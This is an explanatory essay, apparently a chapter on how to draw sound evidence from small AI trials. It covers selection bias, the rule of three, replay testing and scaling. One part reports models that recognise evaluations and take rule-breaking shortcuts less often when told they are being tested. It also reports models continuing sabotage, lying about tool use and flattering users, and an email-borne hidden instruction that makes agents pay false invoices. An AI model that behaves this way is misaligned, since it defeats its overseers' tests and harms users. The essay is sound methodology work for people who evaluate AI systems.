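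0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%,

and the apparent benefit would have vanished.

Officials don't need perfect judgement to create this illusion. If they classify four out of five firms of each kind correctly, 49% of the admitted firms and 26% of the refused ones will succeed, a difference of 23 points. The comparison can even hide harm. If the sandbox admits only strong firms but wastes so much of their time that their success rate falls from 60% to 50%, it will still seem to add 30 points.

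### Whether admission helped firms raise money

In practice, researchers cannot directly tell which firms are strong and which are weak, so they need another way to make a fair comparison. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, used the dates when firms entered the FCA's programme. They matched records of investment deals from 2014 to mid-2019 with the firms in the first five cohorts. They excluded firms with missing data and those belonging to large or listed companies, which left 56 firms.

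They compared firms that had just entered with firms that would enter later. Both groups eventually entered, so a lasting difference in quality between admitted and refused firms cannot explain the result. Firms that entered raised 14.8% more capital over the next two years, or about $700,000 at the average deal size. Their chance of raising money in a given quarter rose by about 3 percentage points, from an average of 6%. The gain peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded after about two years.

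Cornelli and colleagues also compared 54 of the sandbox firms with 158 firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, business status and the chief executive's gender. They found a gain of 15.1%. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), adds that firms in the sandbox survived longer and patented more.

Neither comparison removes selection completely. A firm decides when to apply, and the FCA wants firms that are ready to test. A firm that has just finished its product is ready for the sandbox and for investors at the same time, and might have raised the money anyway. Cornelli and colleagues found no sign that firms were already raising more before they entered. This makes gradual improvement an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a sudden improvement in the same few months as entry. The 158 outside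 firms were not applicants that the FCA had turned down, and none of the characteristics used to match them measures whether a product is new or useful, which is what the FCA selects for.

The percentage is also approximate. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logarithms, which makes the size of the result depend partly on the unit of money they used. Methods that treat the zeros differently still gave a positive effect.

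Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same sandbox and found no such gain. They paired each sandbox firm with a fast-growing start-up from the same industry and founding year. The sandbox firms averaged 22 employees, compared with 11 for the others, and raised money in 17% of quarters, compared with 13%. But the sandbox firms did no better after entering than before. The result was similar when the researchers compared only earlier and later entrants, as Cornelli's team had done. They think the two studies disagree partly because the teams adjusted differently for a firm's age and other characteristics.

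Hellmann and colleagues had only 38 sandbox firms in their main funding analysis, so they could have missed a modest gain. Still, a result that depends on such choices is weak evidence that sandboxes work. Hellmann and colleagues also found that after a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry and raised money. If the sandbox caused that, firms outside it benefited too, and comparing sandbox firms with them understates the sandbox's effect.

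### Why the first places to try something are unusual

Randomly choosing who gets a treatment does not correct for an unusual trial site. The result will be right for that site but may have little external validity, which is how far a result holds for other people, places and times.

*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) measured this problem using a rare set of 111 randomised trials of one programme, which the company Opower had run with 58 American electricity suppliers, covering 8.6 million households. Opower posted letters that compared a household's electricity use with its neighbours' and gave tips on saving energy.

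The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% in the first ten trials and by an average of 1.26% in the next 101. Allcott used detailed data on half a million households in the early trials to predict the later results, allowing for differences such as how many homes had electric heating. The predictions were still 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high. In a national programme, an error of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

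The decline between earlier and later trials arose partly because suppliers often chose to begin with their heaviest users, who had the most to cut, before moving on to other customers. The other reasons were mostly unplanned. Suppliers in richer and more environmentalist areas joined sooner, and their customers also responded more to the letters. Investor-owned suppliers tended to wait until others had shown that the programme worked, and their customers responded less, perhaps because they trusted the company less. The supplier characteristics Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline.

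Opower's founders recruited their first ten partners by approaching people they knew and then calling energy suppliers that seemed likely to be interested. An AI company looking for its first corporate customers will probably do the same. The firms that agree will have keen managers, tidy records and capable technical staff, all of which also help an AI agent to work well. Ten successful pilots at such firms are therefore much weaker evidence that the agent will work well elsewhere than ten at firms chosen at random.

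### Developers who would not work without AI

Selection can also make a system look worse than it is. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, nearly all of which were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%.

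That gap is a reason to distrust what participants say about their own speed. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers in late 2025, who put their productivity gain at 50%. They may have been right, since they had newer tools. But people who work for an AI company are likely to be skilled with its products and to like them, and the survey cannot show how much of the reported gain came from the tools themselves.

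The slowdown applied to a narrow group. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had found that 96 Google engineers finished a set task about 21% faster with the company's AI features. Both trials assigned AI at random, but the people, tasks and tools differed. Becker and colleagues noted that programmers who relied heavily on AI might have been less willing to join, but could not tell whether this had affected the result.

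METR (2026), which had run the 16-person trial, began a new one in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then, developers' reluctance to work without AI had become the main problem. More people refused to join because they would have to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Some left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned that way.

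The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took an estimated 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have saved no time. METR considers them unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30. The true average saving is

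0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21.5%.

If the developer holds back the 30 tasks on which AI helps most, even a perfectly randomised trial will find a saving of only 5%.

The tools in both trials are now far out of date, and so are the estimates of speed. Speed also becomes harder to measure as tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them. A company that wants to know whether its email agent saves time should therefore compare work with and without the agent in the first weeks, before staff come to depend on it.

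### What safer users leave undiscovered

In safety tests, choosing capable participants usually makes a system look better. Allcott describes two large American trials in the 1990s of an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck. To take part, surgeons and hospitals needed experience with the operation and a record of few deaths. After the trials found that the operation worked, its use nearly doubled. Death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and some patients at those hospitals might have done better with drug treatment.

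More recent evidence shows that the gap varies by procedure. *Procedural Risks of Carotid Intervention in 19,000 Patients* compares ordinary practice with several trials. In ordinary practice, 10 of 307 patients with symptoms who had a stent (a small tube that holds the artery open) died, or 3.3%, compared with 0.4% to 2.8% in the trials. Deaths after surgery were about as rare as in the trials. Ten deaths are too few for a precise comparison, but *Effectiveness of Transcarotid vs Transfemoral Carotid Stenting for Stroke Prevention* also found higher risks in practice. It notes that doctors in stent trials must meet strict standards and often carry out their first procedures under supervision.

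Employees and vetted partners resemble those doctors. Suppose the email agent makes a mistake that could cause harm in 1 task in 1,000. If experienced staff catch 95% of these mistakes, 5 in every 100,000 tasks will cause harm. If ordinary customers catch 60%, the same agent will cause harm in 40.

Employees and partners also have more reason than the public to avoid misusing the agent, because they can lose their jobs or contracts. If 1 person in 10,000 would use it for fraud, a pilot with 200 people will probably include no such person, while a release to a million people will include about 100. Making the pilot somewhat larger would hardly help, so the company has to pay skilled testers to attack the system, as Utah's outside testers did with Doctronic's.

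Vulnerable people are also missing, in their case because organisers rightly keep them out of early trials. A child, or someone in the middle of a mental health crisis, may believe a confident wrong answer that an office worker would dismiss. Few such people will take part in a staff trial of a chatbot, so organisers cannot learn from it how the chatbot responds to them.

Enthusiasts are harder to predict. They may forgive mistakes and not report them. They also tend to give an agent more powers and harder tasks than ordinary users would, so they may run into faults that others would not meet for months.

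### Ways to correct for selection

Random admission removes the organiser's influence over who gets in. If 60 eligible firms apply for 30 places, the regulator can draw lots and later compare the firms admitted with those left out. The regulator has already rejected firms that fall short and may be poor at ranking the rest, so drawing lots may be less unfair to the better applicants than it seems.

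The FCA may seldom have had more eligible firms than places. When it accepted the first 24 firms, it said it had expanded its team to meet demand (Finextra, *FCA to kickstart sandbox with 24 applicants*). It could still have drawn lots to decide which firms started at once and which waited six months for the next cohort. No firm would have lost a place, and the comparison between earlier and later entrants would not have depended on when each firm felt ready. The FCA would still have learned nothing from the lottery about firms that never apply.

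To deal with that, an organiser can draw participants at random from everyone who might eventually use the system. Allcott tested this on the 111 energy trials and found that even a fairly small random draw of sites predicted the overall average better than the sites that had gone first. But people and organisations can refuse. The original plan for an evaluation of American job training programmes in the 1980s was to choose sites at random, but only 16 of the 200 sites approached agreed to take part.

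It is easier to set quotas. The company could reserve 60 of its 200 places for staff who rarely try new software and 20 for people who use a screen reader. This guarantees that the trial includes some people from groups it would miss if it relied on volunteers. But reluctant employees who accept a reserved place are probably less reluctant than those who ignore three invitations, so the company should also try to recruit people who don't respond, by offering time off other duties or extra pay.

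Following up refused applicants, as suggested earlier for sandboxes, also helps, but the comparison is imperfect, partly because refused firms may get help too. The FCA offered other assistance to 40 of the first 69 applicants. If officials scored each application, researchers could compare firms just above the pass mark with those just below it, since the two groups should be nearly alike. But with about 25 firms in a cohort, they would need several years of data.

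Reweighting corrects the results for known differences between participants and later users. Suppose 160 of the 200 participants are confident with software and suffer a harmful mistake in 1% of sessions, while the other 40 suffer one in 5%. If everyone uses the agent equally often, the trial's average is 1.8%. If only 30% of future users are confident, a better forecast is

0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 5% = 3.8%.

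This works only if the company has recorded the right characteristics and if the 40 less confident participants resemble less confident people elsewhere. It cannot account for groups with no members in the trial. Allcott's adjusted predictions failed even with ten trials and half a million households, and one of his two methods increased the error. Adjusting for differences between suppliers was unreliable until he had about 25 trials, more than most AI companies will have before a launch.

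Bounds show how much the missing people could change the result. In the staff survey, 135 of the 150 people who stayed would recommend the agent. The figure for all 200 is 68% if none of the 50 who left would recommend it, and 93% if all of them would. The true figure must lie in this range, so a majority of the 200 would recommend the agent.

For rare harms, bounds are often too wide to be useful. If 3 of the 150 had a serious incident and nobody knows about the 50, the share of participants harmed could be anything from

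3/200 = 1.5% to 53/200 = 26.5%.

No calculation can narrow that range without further assumptions. The company would do better to call the 50 people who left and review the agent's logs for their accounts.

METR's plans for its next trials show that fixing one problem can make another worse. Assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. Giving everyone the same tasks would also stop this, but those tasks may not resemble real work. Short trials with higher pay may be the best compromise, because more people will put up with a week without AI than several months.

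### The case for starting with safer users

The first people to try an AI agent need not be a random sample of the public. Allcott does not criticise suppliers for starting with the customers most likely to respond, which makes sense when an organiser can reach only some people or does not yet know whether a programme works. The reason for choosing participants is stronger when the system is risky. Experienced staff can spot errors, understand what they are agreeing to and stop the agent when it misbehaves, so discovering each fault does less harm.

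If trained staff cannot use the agent without serious incidents, ordinary customers probably can't either, unless the staff gave it far riskier work. Serious incidents in a staff trial are therefore strong evidence against going further. If the trial goes well, the company has learned only that the agent is safe enough in favourable conditions, which justifies a trial with a slightly less protected group.

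The company should fill that next group with people who differ from the first group. Ten more engineers would add little, but ten randomly chosen people from the sales office could show whether beginners notice the mistakes that engineers caught. A colleague would approve each message before it goes out. The company can include the most vulnerable users last, and only if it expects them to use the agent. Before then, it can test the agent on invented conversations written with the help of people who work with such users. If it never tests the agent with these users with safeguards in place, it should also keep them out of the general release, because otherwise they would first use the agent without supervision.

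## Getting sound evidence from a small trial

A trial can have the right participants and still be too small to show that a system is safe. Suppose the 200 employees finish their month with the email agent after 20,000 sessions, and nobody has reported a serious incident. The company needs to know how dangerous the agent could be and still produce that record.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent fails in a share p of sessions, and each session is independent of the others. The chance that all of n sessions go well is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

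(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a trial of that size would have had at least a 95% chance of turning up a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever someone reports an operation with no complications. The paper states the rule for more than 30 cases. For 30 cases the rule gives 10%, close to the exact limit of 9.5%, but for ten cases it gives 30%, compared with an exact limit of 26%.

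In the first stage of Utah's prescription trial, doctors check renewals for 250 patients. Suppose they checked one renewal for each patient and found none dangerous. The upper limit on the rate of dangerous renewals would be 3/250, or 1.2%. If the AI then issued 14,400 renewals in a year, as in the earlier example, about 170 of them could be dangerous and still be consistent with the doctors' results.

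The rule also shows how many sessions a trial needs to reveal a known kind of failure. If a model misbehaves in 1 session in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The email trial, with 20,000 sessions, would have an 86% chance.

This shows a weakness in the company's stopping rule, which was based on tolerating one serious incident per 10,000 sessions. Even after a month with no serious incidents, the upper limit on the incident rate would be 3/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700, so the company could not claim with 95% confidence that the agent meets its standard. The 200 employees would have to go six weeks without a serious incident to support that claim.

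However, an upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the 95% limit in further calculations, out of caution, may lead to worse decisions. Suppose 0.8% of renewals at ordinary clinics are dangerous. A state that treated the 1.2% upper limit as the AI's failure rate would reject the AI. But if every failure rate had seemed equally likely before the trial, the expected failure rate after 250 clean renewals would be 1/252, or about 0.4%, which favours the AI.

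The article also recommends using what people knew before the trial, such as the record of similar systems. That makes good use of scarce data, but it lets a company pick comparisons that favor its own system. The company should choose the comparisons before it sees any results and report its findings with and without them.

### Driverless miles

Rare harms can require an enormous trial. In 2013, Americans suffered about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need

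3 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. RAND, an American research institute, published this calculation in 2016, when the most that any developer had driven was about 1.3 million miles. In the RAND report, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test drives alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, because existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years.

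Waymo has now covered almost that distance. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, driven up to June, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. This is much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths, because even a large reduction is hard to detect when few deaths are expected. At the national rates for 2013, human drivers covering 270 million miles would have had crashes causing about 208 injuries but only three deaths. A single death would also raise the distance required from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

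Kalra and Paddock asked what developers could prove before they let the public use the cars. Waymo built up its record largely by carrying passengers, so its mileage supports their point that developers could not gather the evidence before public use. Regulators who wanted that evidence had to allow limited use on weaker evidence and watch the results.

### Why real trials fall short of the formula

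The formula assumes that sessions are independent, but one employee's sessions resemble each other. Suppose the agent fails whenever a mailbox contains a certain kind of calendar invitation. A hundred sessions by an employee who never receives one provide no more evidence about this fault than one session. For faults like this, the sample is 200 mailboxes, so the upper limit is 3/200, or 1.5% of mailboxes. With a million customers, the agent could fail repeatedly for 15,000 of them.

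Updates shrink the sample too. If the company changes the model after 15,000 sessions, only the last 5,000 involve the version it plans to sell, and the upper limit rises from 0.015% to 0.06%. If it retrains the agent every night, each version runs for only about 1,000 sessions, and the limit rises to 0.3%. Results from earlier versions are still some evidence, but behaviour can change a lot between versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two successive Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut that broke the rules. Fable 5.1 took it in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%.

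Some harms go unnoticed until long after a trial. After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of tests in which it thought its models might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of records. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found that set and, in it, a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. A month-long trial that January would have ended with no break-in on record. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

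Testers can estimate how much they miss. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built an automated monitor to detect cheating in its tests and checked it against examples that people had found by hand. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. If a monitor catches a share s of failures and reports none, the upper limit becomes

3 / (n × s).

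The effects of these problems multiply. With 5,000 sessions on the final version and a monitor that catches half of all failures, the limit for the email agent is 3/2,500, or 0.12%. That is eight times the 0.015% the company would get by dividing three by 20,000, and it doesn't yet account for similarity between sessions.

### When a model recognises a test

All these calculations also assume that the system will behave the same way after the trial as during it. Evaluation awareness makes that assumption doubtful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

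That figure does not show that the model behaved differently as a result. Anthropic tried to measure this by examining the model's internal activity during automated audits and counting the cases in which recognizing a test seemed to shape a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the results, which put such cases at 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how the choices changed. A model might behave better because it suspects a test, or it might merely remark that the scenario is artificial, and these would have very different consequences for safety.

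Reading what a model writes is not enough to detect the problem. AISI tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found that it correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Its predecessor identified evaluations less often (72%) but disclosed this more often (in 11% of interactions).

Running the same task with and without a clue that it is a test shows directly whether awareness matters. peralice added one sentence to the task with the shortcut, telling the model that it was in a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Testing the newer model only with the clue would have underestimated its rate almost fivefold. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it tentative, and chose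 the clue that had seemed most revealing in earlier tests, so the effect may be larger or smaller on other tasks.

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. In each situation, an agent on a long task met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. For example, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a restriction that it would respect in real use.

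Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the test's true purpose changed the success rate substantially, and naming a false purpose changed it in the opposite direction. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added sentence revealed both that there was a benchmark and what it measured.

So a test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and the company cannot correct for this by marking down every good result. But it can remove clues that the model is being tested. The email agent should have the same standing instructions in the trial as in the finished product, with no mention of a pilot or reviewers. The company could also repeat a sample of tasks with a sentence about testing added, and distrust its other tests if the results change.

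Whether a test finds misbehavior also depends on where the test begins. AISI found no case in which a model started to sabotage research unprompted. But when testers presented models with sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI cautions that its methods are still in development and that evaluation awareness is increasing, so even its findings of no sabotage are provisional.

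### Replaying past work

Replaying real tasks avoids many of the clues that let a model recognise a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with an older model, removing that model's last reply and having the new model write another. An automated grader then counts undesired behaviour, such as lying about tool use, to forecast how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI checks the forecast by applying the same grader to live conversations.

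The replays looked realistic to the model. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of live ones and nearly 100% of tasks in ordinary tests. The live figure shows that models sometimes class real conversations as tests. AISI's 96% would be easier to interpret alongside a figure for how often Mythos 5.2 makes the same mistake in real use.

The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that really occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies might have been forecast to occur 15 times or about 7. That is accurate enough for many decisions, but the largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast that the model would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it did so in 35.2.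 Most of the largest errors arose because the replay did not reproduce the live system closely enough, especially its tools.

Tools are an even bigger difficulty for an agent. If the company replays last month's mail with the real mail server connected, customers will receive last month's answers again. OpenAI dealt with this by having another model imitate the tools' responses. It tried the method on 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used a coding agent, and checked whether an automated judge could tell the imitations from the real thing. At first the judge picked the imitation as real in only 11.6% of comparisons. Once the imitating model had the original code and a store of recorded tool responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected of a perfect imitation.

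| | Replay | Limited live use |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | Nobody to new actions, though old messages are private | Participants and everyone the system reaches |
| Comparing versions | Every version can face the same tasks | Each version meets different tasks |
| What happens after a mistake | Unknown, because OpenAI's method stops after one reply | Visible, if somebody looks |
| New ways of using the system | Absent from old records | Appear as people find them |
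| Very rare failures | OpenAI expects to miss those below about 1 in 200,000 messages | Usually missed as well, because small trials have fewer tasks |

Replay therefore helps most with the problem of frequent updates. The company could run each night's version of the email agent on the same 20,000 old sessions before any employee uses it. If replay correctly predicts the rate of mistakes in the first weeks of live use, the company has grounds to rely on it more for later versions.

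Unlike a replay, live use shows how people respond to what the new system did. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using AI models to search for such responses. A user who writes "I never asked you to delete that" points to a failure that nobody had thought to test for. This search finds only harms that the user notices, so it would miss a private letter that the agent sent to someone else without the user's knowledge.

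Outsiders rarely have a company's records, but they can replay public conversations. OpenAI tried this with about 100,000 chats that users had agreed to share in the WildChat collection. Forecasts from these chats were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. OpenAI points out that the chats are old and that people probably did not share their most sensitive ones. An outside group could still use these chats to check roughly whether a company's published rates are plausible.

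### Measures that point the wrong way

A large, realistic trial can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that its standard tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update in a comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured flattery, and it released the update because the results it had were favourable.

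The result was misleading even though the users' preference was real, because people may well prefer a flattering reply each time they see one and still be worse off after a month of them. An average can also hide harm to a few users. If 999 users enjoy the warmer tone and one stops taking necessary medicine because the chatbot praised the decision, the update will still come out far ahead in the comparison.

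The same preference had also shaped the model. The forum essay *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* blames OpenAI for training GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's account lists the ratings as one of several likely causes. A good score is weak evidence when developers have trained the system to do well on a similar measure. The company should keep at least one important measure out of the agent's training, such as whether customers had to write again about the same problem.

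Two British government trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, show how much a trial's results depend on how it measures time. In the cross-government trial, 20,000 civil servants used Copilot for three months in late 2024. The Government Digital Service reported in 2025 that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The users estimated the savings themselves, and the trial had no comparison group working without Copilot.

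The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own pilot, with 1,000 licences, in the same period. Its staff also reported saving time, particularly on writing, and 72% were satisfied. But the department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. When evaluators watched people do set tasks, those with Copilot made presentation slides about seven minutes faster than those without it, but the slides were worse. They also analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less accurately.

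The observed tasks involved few people, so they do not prove that Copilot was useless, and a later version may do better. Both reports could be right, since someone can write a memo faster without the department getting more done. But a minister who read only the first would have had a much stronger case for buying licences. Self-reported savings deserve particular suspicion because programmers in METR's first trial thought that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

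An AI system can also save one person time while taking up more of other people's. Suppose the email agent saves an employee five minutes on a message but makes the message longer, so that each of its 20 readers spends an extra minute on it. The employee would truthfully report saving five minutes, even though the employee and the readers together lost a net 15 minutes.

### What to settle before the trial

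Many of these mistakes are easier to prevent than to correct. If the company measures 20 things that the agent does not affect, and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of at least one false finding (1 − 0.95^20, if the measures are independent). It could then feature that finding in its announcement. Choosing the main measure beforehand keeps the company from picking one after seeing the results, and publishing the choice lets others check whether the company kept to it.

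For the email agent, the published plan might look like this.

| What to settle | A possible entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the agent resolve customers' requests faster without causing more harm? |
| Comparison group | Forty teams of ten; a lottery decides which 20 start now and which 20 start a month later |
| Main outcome | Time from a customer's first message to the last one about the same request, taken from the mail server |
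| Harms | Lost files, messages to the wrong person, complaints and hours spent on corrections, counted in the same way in both groups |
| Version | One fixed model with fixed instructions and tools; separate results for any emergency change |
| People who drop out | The company still counts their results and asks why they stopped |
| Criteria for going on | Requests resolved at least 10% faster, no confidential message sent to an outsider, and fewer serious incidents than the stopping rule allows |

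The lottery keeps teams together because colleagues share work, and an employee without the agent may spend the day answering messages that the agent wrote. Assigning whole teams makes the groups easier to compare, but it leaves the trial with 40 independent units rather than 400. The company should work out in advance whether 40 is enough to detect a 10% improvement. Comparing rare harms requires a much larger sample. The company would need about 2,300 independent requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mistakes from 2% of requests to 1%.

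Publishing a plan in advance is most valuable when a result disappoints. Before checking their forecasts for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses, including that replay would predict rates of misbehaviour better than assuming the new model would behave like the old one. Replay did not do better on the measure they had chosen. It did much better for behaviours whose rates changed a lot, and without a registered plan they could have reported only that result. They also disclose that they updated their method after the model's release but before looking at the live results.

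Medicine has reporting guidelines for AI that a company could adapt. DECIDE-AI (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) covers small, early studies in which an AI system advises doctors on real patients. Researchers who follow it should report who used the system, how those users learned to use it, how often they disagreed with it, what errors occurred and what changed in the system during the study. CONSORT-AI (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) adds 14 items to the standard guideline for randomised trials. Researchers must state the version of the algorithm, how they selected and handled its input data, how they analysed its errors and what skills its users needed.

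For the email trial, DECIDE-AI suits the stage with the first ten employees, and CONSORT-AI suits the stage that assigns teams by lottery. Neither guideline was written for an agent that acts by itself, so the company should also report the agent's permissions, the actions it took without approval and the people it reached outside the company. Full reporting won't make a weak trial strong, but it lets readers see problems, such as an agent that changed four times or a failure to count the messages that went astray.

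### What each kind of trial can establish

The table runs from the weakest evidence about a system's effects in ordinary use to the strongest.

| Kind of trial | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration to keen volunteers | The system can do the task at least sometimes | How often it fails |
| Set tasks in a test environment | Whether it has certain abilities and known faults | Whether it behaves the same way at work |
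| Replay of past work | Roughly how often common faults would occur | What follows from a mistake |
| Running alongside people, with nobody acting on its output | How its decisions compare with theirs on current cases | How people would use or misuse its output |
| Live pilot without a comparison group | New kinds of failure, and whether people can use it | Whether it improved anything |
| Live pilot with a matched or earlier comparison group | A likely effect | Whether the groups differed in some other way |
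| Randomised live trial | The average effect on these participants | The effect on other people and over longer periods |
| Randomised trial at representative sites, with long follow-up | The average effect in general use | Very rare harms, and the effect of later versions |

The order would differ for other questions, such as how easily people could misuse the system. One serious failure in a demonstration is also enough to disprove a claim that the system never fails.

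A company should start with the least risky trial that can answer its next question. A replay can show whether the email agent often picks the wrong recipient before any employee relies on it. The company needs live use to learn whether employees stop checking the address line after the second week, and a comparison group to learn whether they checked it more carefully before they had the agent.

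## Expanding from a trial to general use

Suppose the company keeps the email trial going for three months, until its 200 employees have completed 60,000 sessions. If the agent makes a serious mistake once in 100,000 sessions on average, the mistake has a 55% chance of never appearing in the trial. The company then sells the agent to two million people, who each use it five times a day. Over those ten million daily sessions, the same mistake happens about 100 times.

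The company then sells the agent to two million people, who each use it five times a day. The same mistake happens about 100 times in those ten million daily sessions.

This calculation assumes that only the number of sessions changes. In practice, the agent will also encounter different people and tasks, with less help available, so its failure rate and benefits will change too.

### What changes when many people use a system

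Supervision usually weakens. If one engineer followed up problems for the 200 employees, the company would need 10,000 engineers to look after two million customers equally well. It may hire 50, leaving each with 40,000 customers. Most customers will also have had no training, and nobody will remind them to report mistakes.

An agent attracts more attackers when more people use it. If a hidden instruction in an email tricked 1% of agents into paying a false $20 invoice, a thief would make about $40 from 200 users but $400,000 from two million, enough to justify months of work. A trial in which nobody attacked the agent is therefore little evidence that it can resist attack.

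People also come to rely on the system. After a year, a customer may have given other jobs to the clerks who used to sort its mail, so switching off the agent would halt the office's work.

A fault that affects many customers at once can overwhelm the people who have to repair it. If an update breaks the agent for 1% of 2 million customers and each of them needs an hour of help, the company faces 20,000 hours of work that morning. In a trial with 200 customers, the same fault would have taken two hours to fix.

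Benefits often shrink when a trial expands, partly because a company tries the AI agent first on the work that suits it best. Some benefits also depend on few others using one. The first estate agency to answer every enquiry within a minute may win customers from slower rivals. Once all agencies do so, customers still get quick replies, but no agency gains an advantage.

### Effects that shrank outside the first trials

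The best evidence on how benefits change when a trial expands comes from public policy. Some governments have "nudge units", teams that test small changes in how officials present a choice, such as rewording a letter so that more people claim a benefit. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest American units, with nudge trials published in academic journals.

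DellaVigna and Linos found that the average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journals, but by only 1.4 points in the government units. They attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which small samples made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves.

A made-up example shows how selective publication can have such a large effect. Suppose a nudge truly adds 2 points, and many teams test it in trials so small that chance typically shifts the result by 3 points. If journals accept only statistically significant gains (here, those above about 5.9 points), roughly one team in ten will publish. The average published gain will be about 7.3 points, even though no team was dishonest.

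So most of the gap arose because the larger figure was exaggerated, not because expansion caused a loss. A company can create the same illusion by running ten small pilots of its agent and basing its forecast on the best two. It should use the average of all ten.

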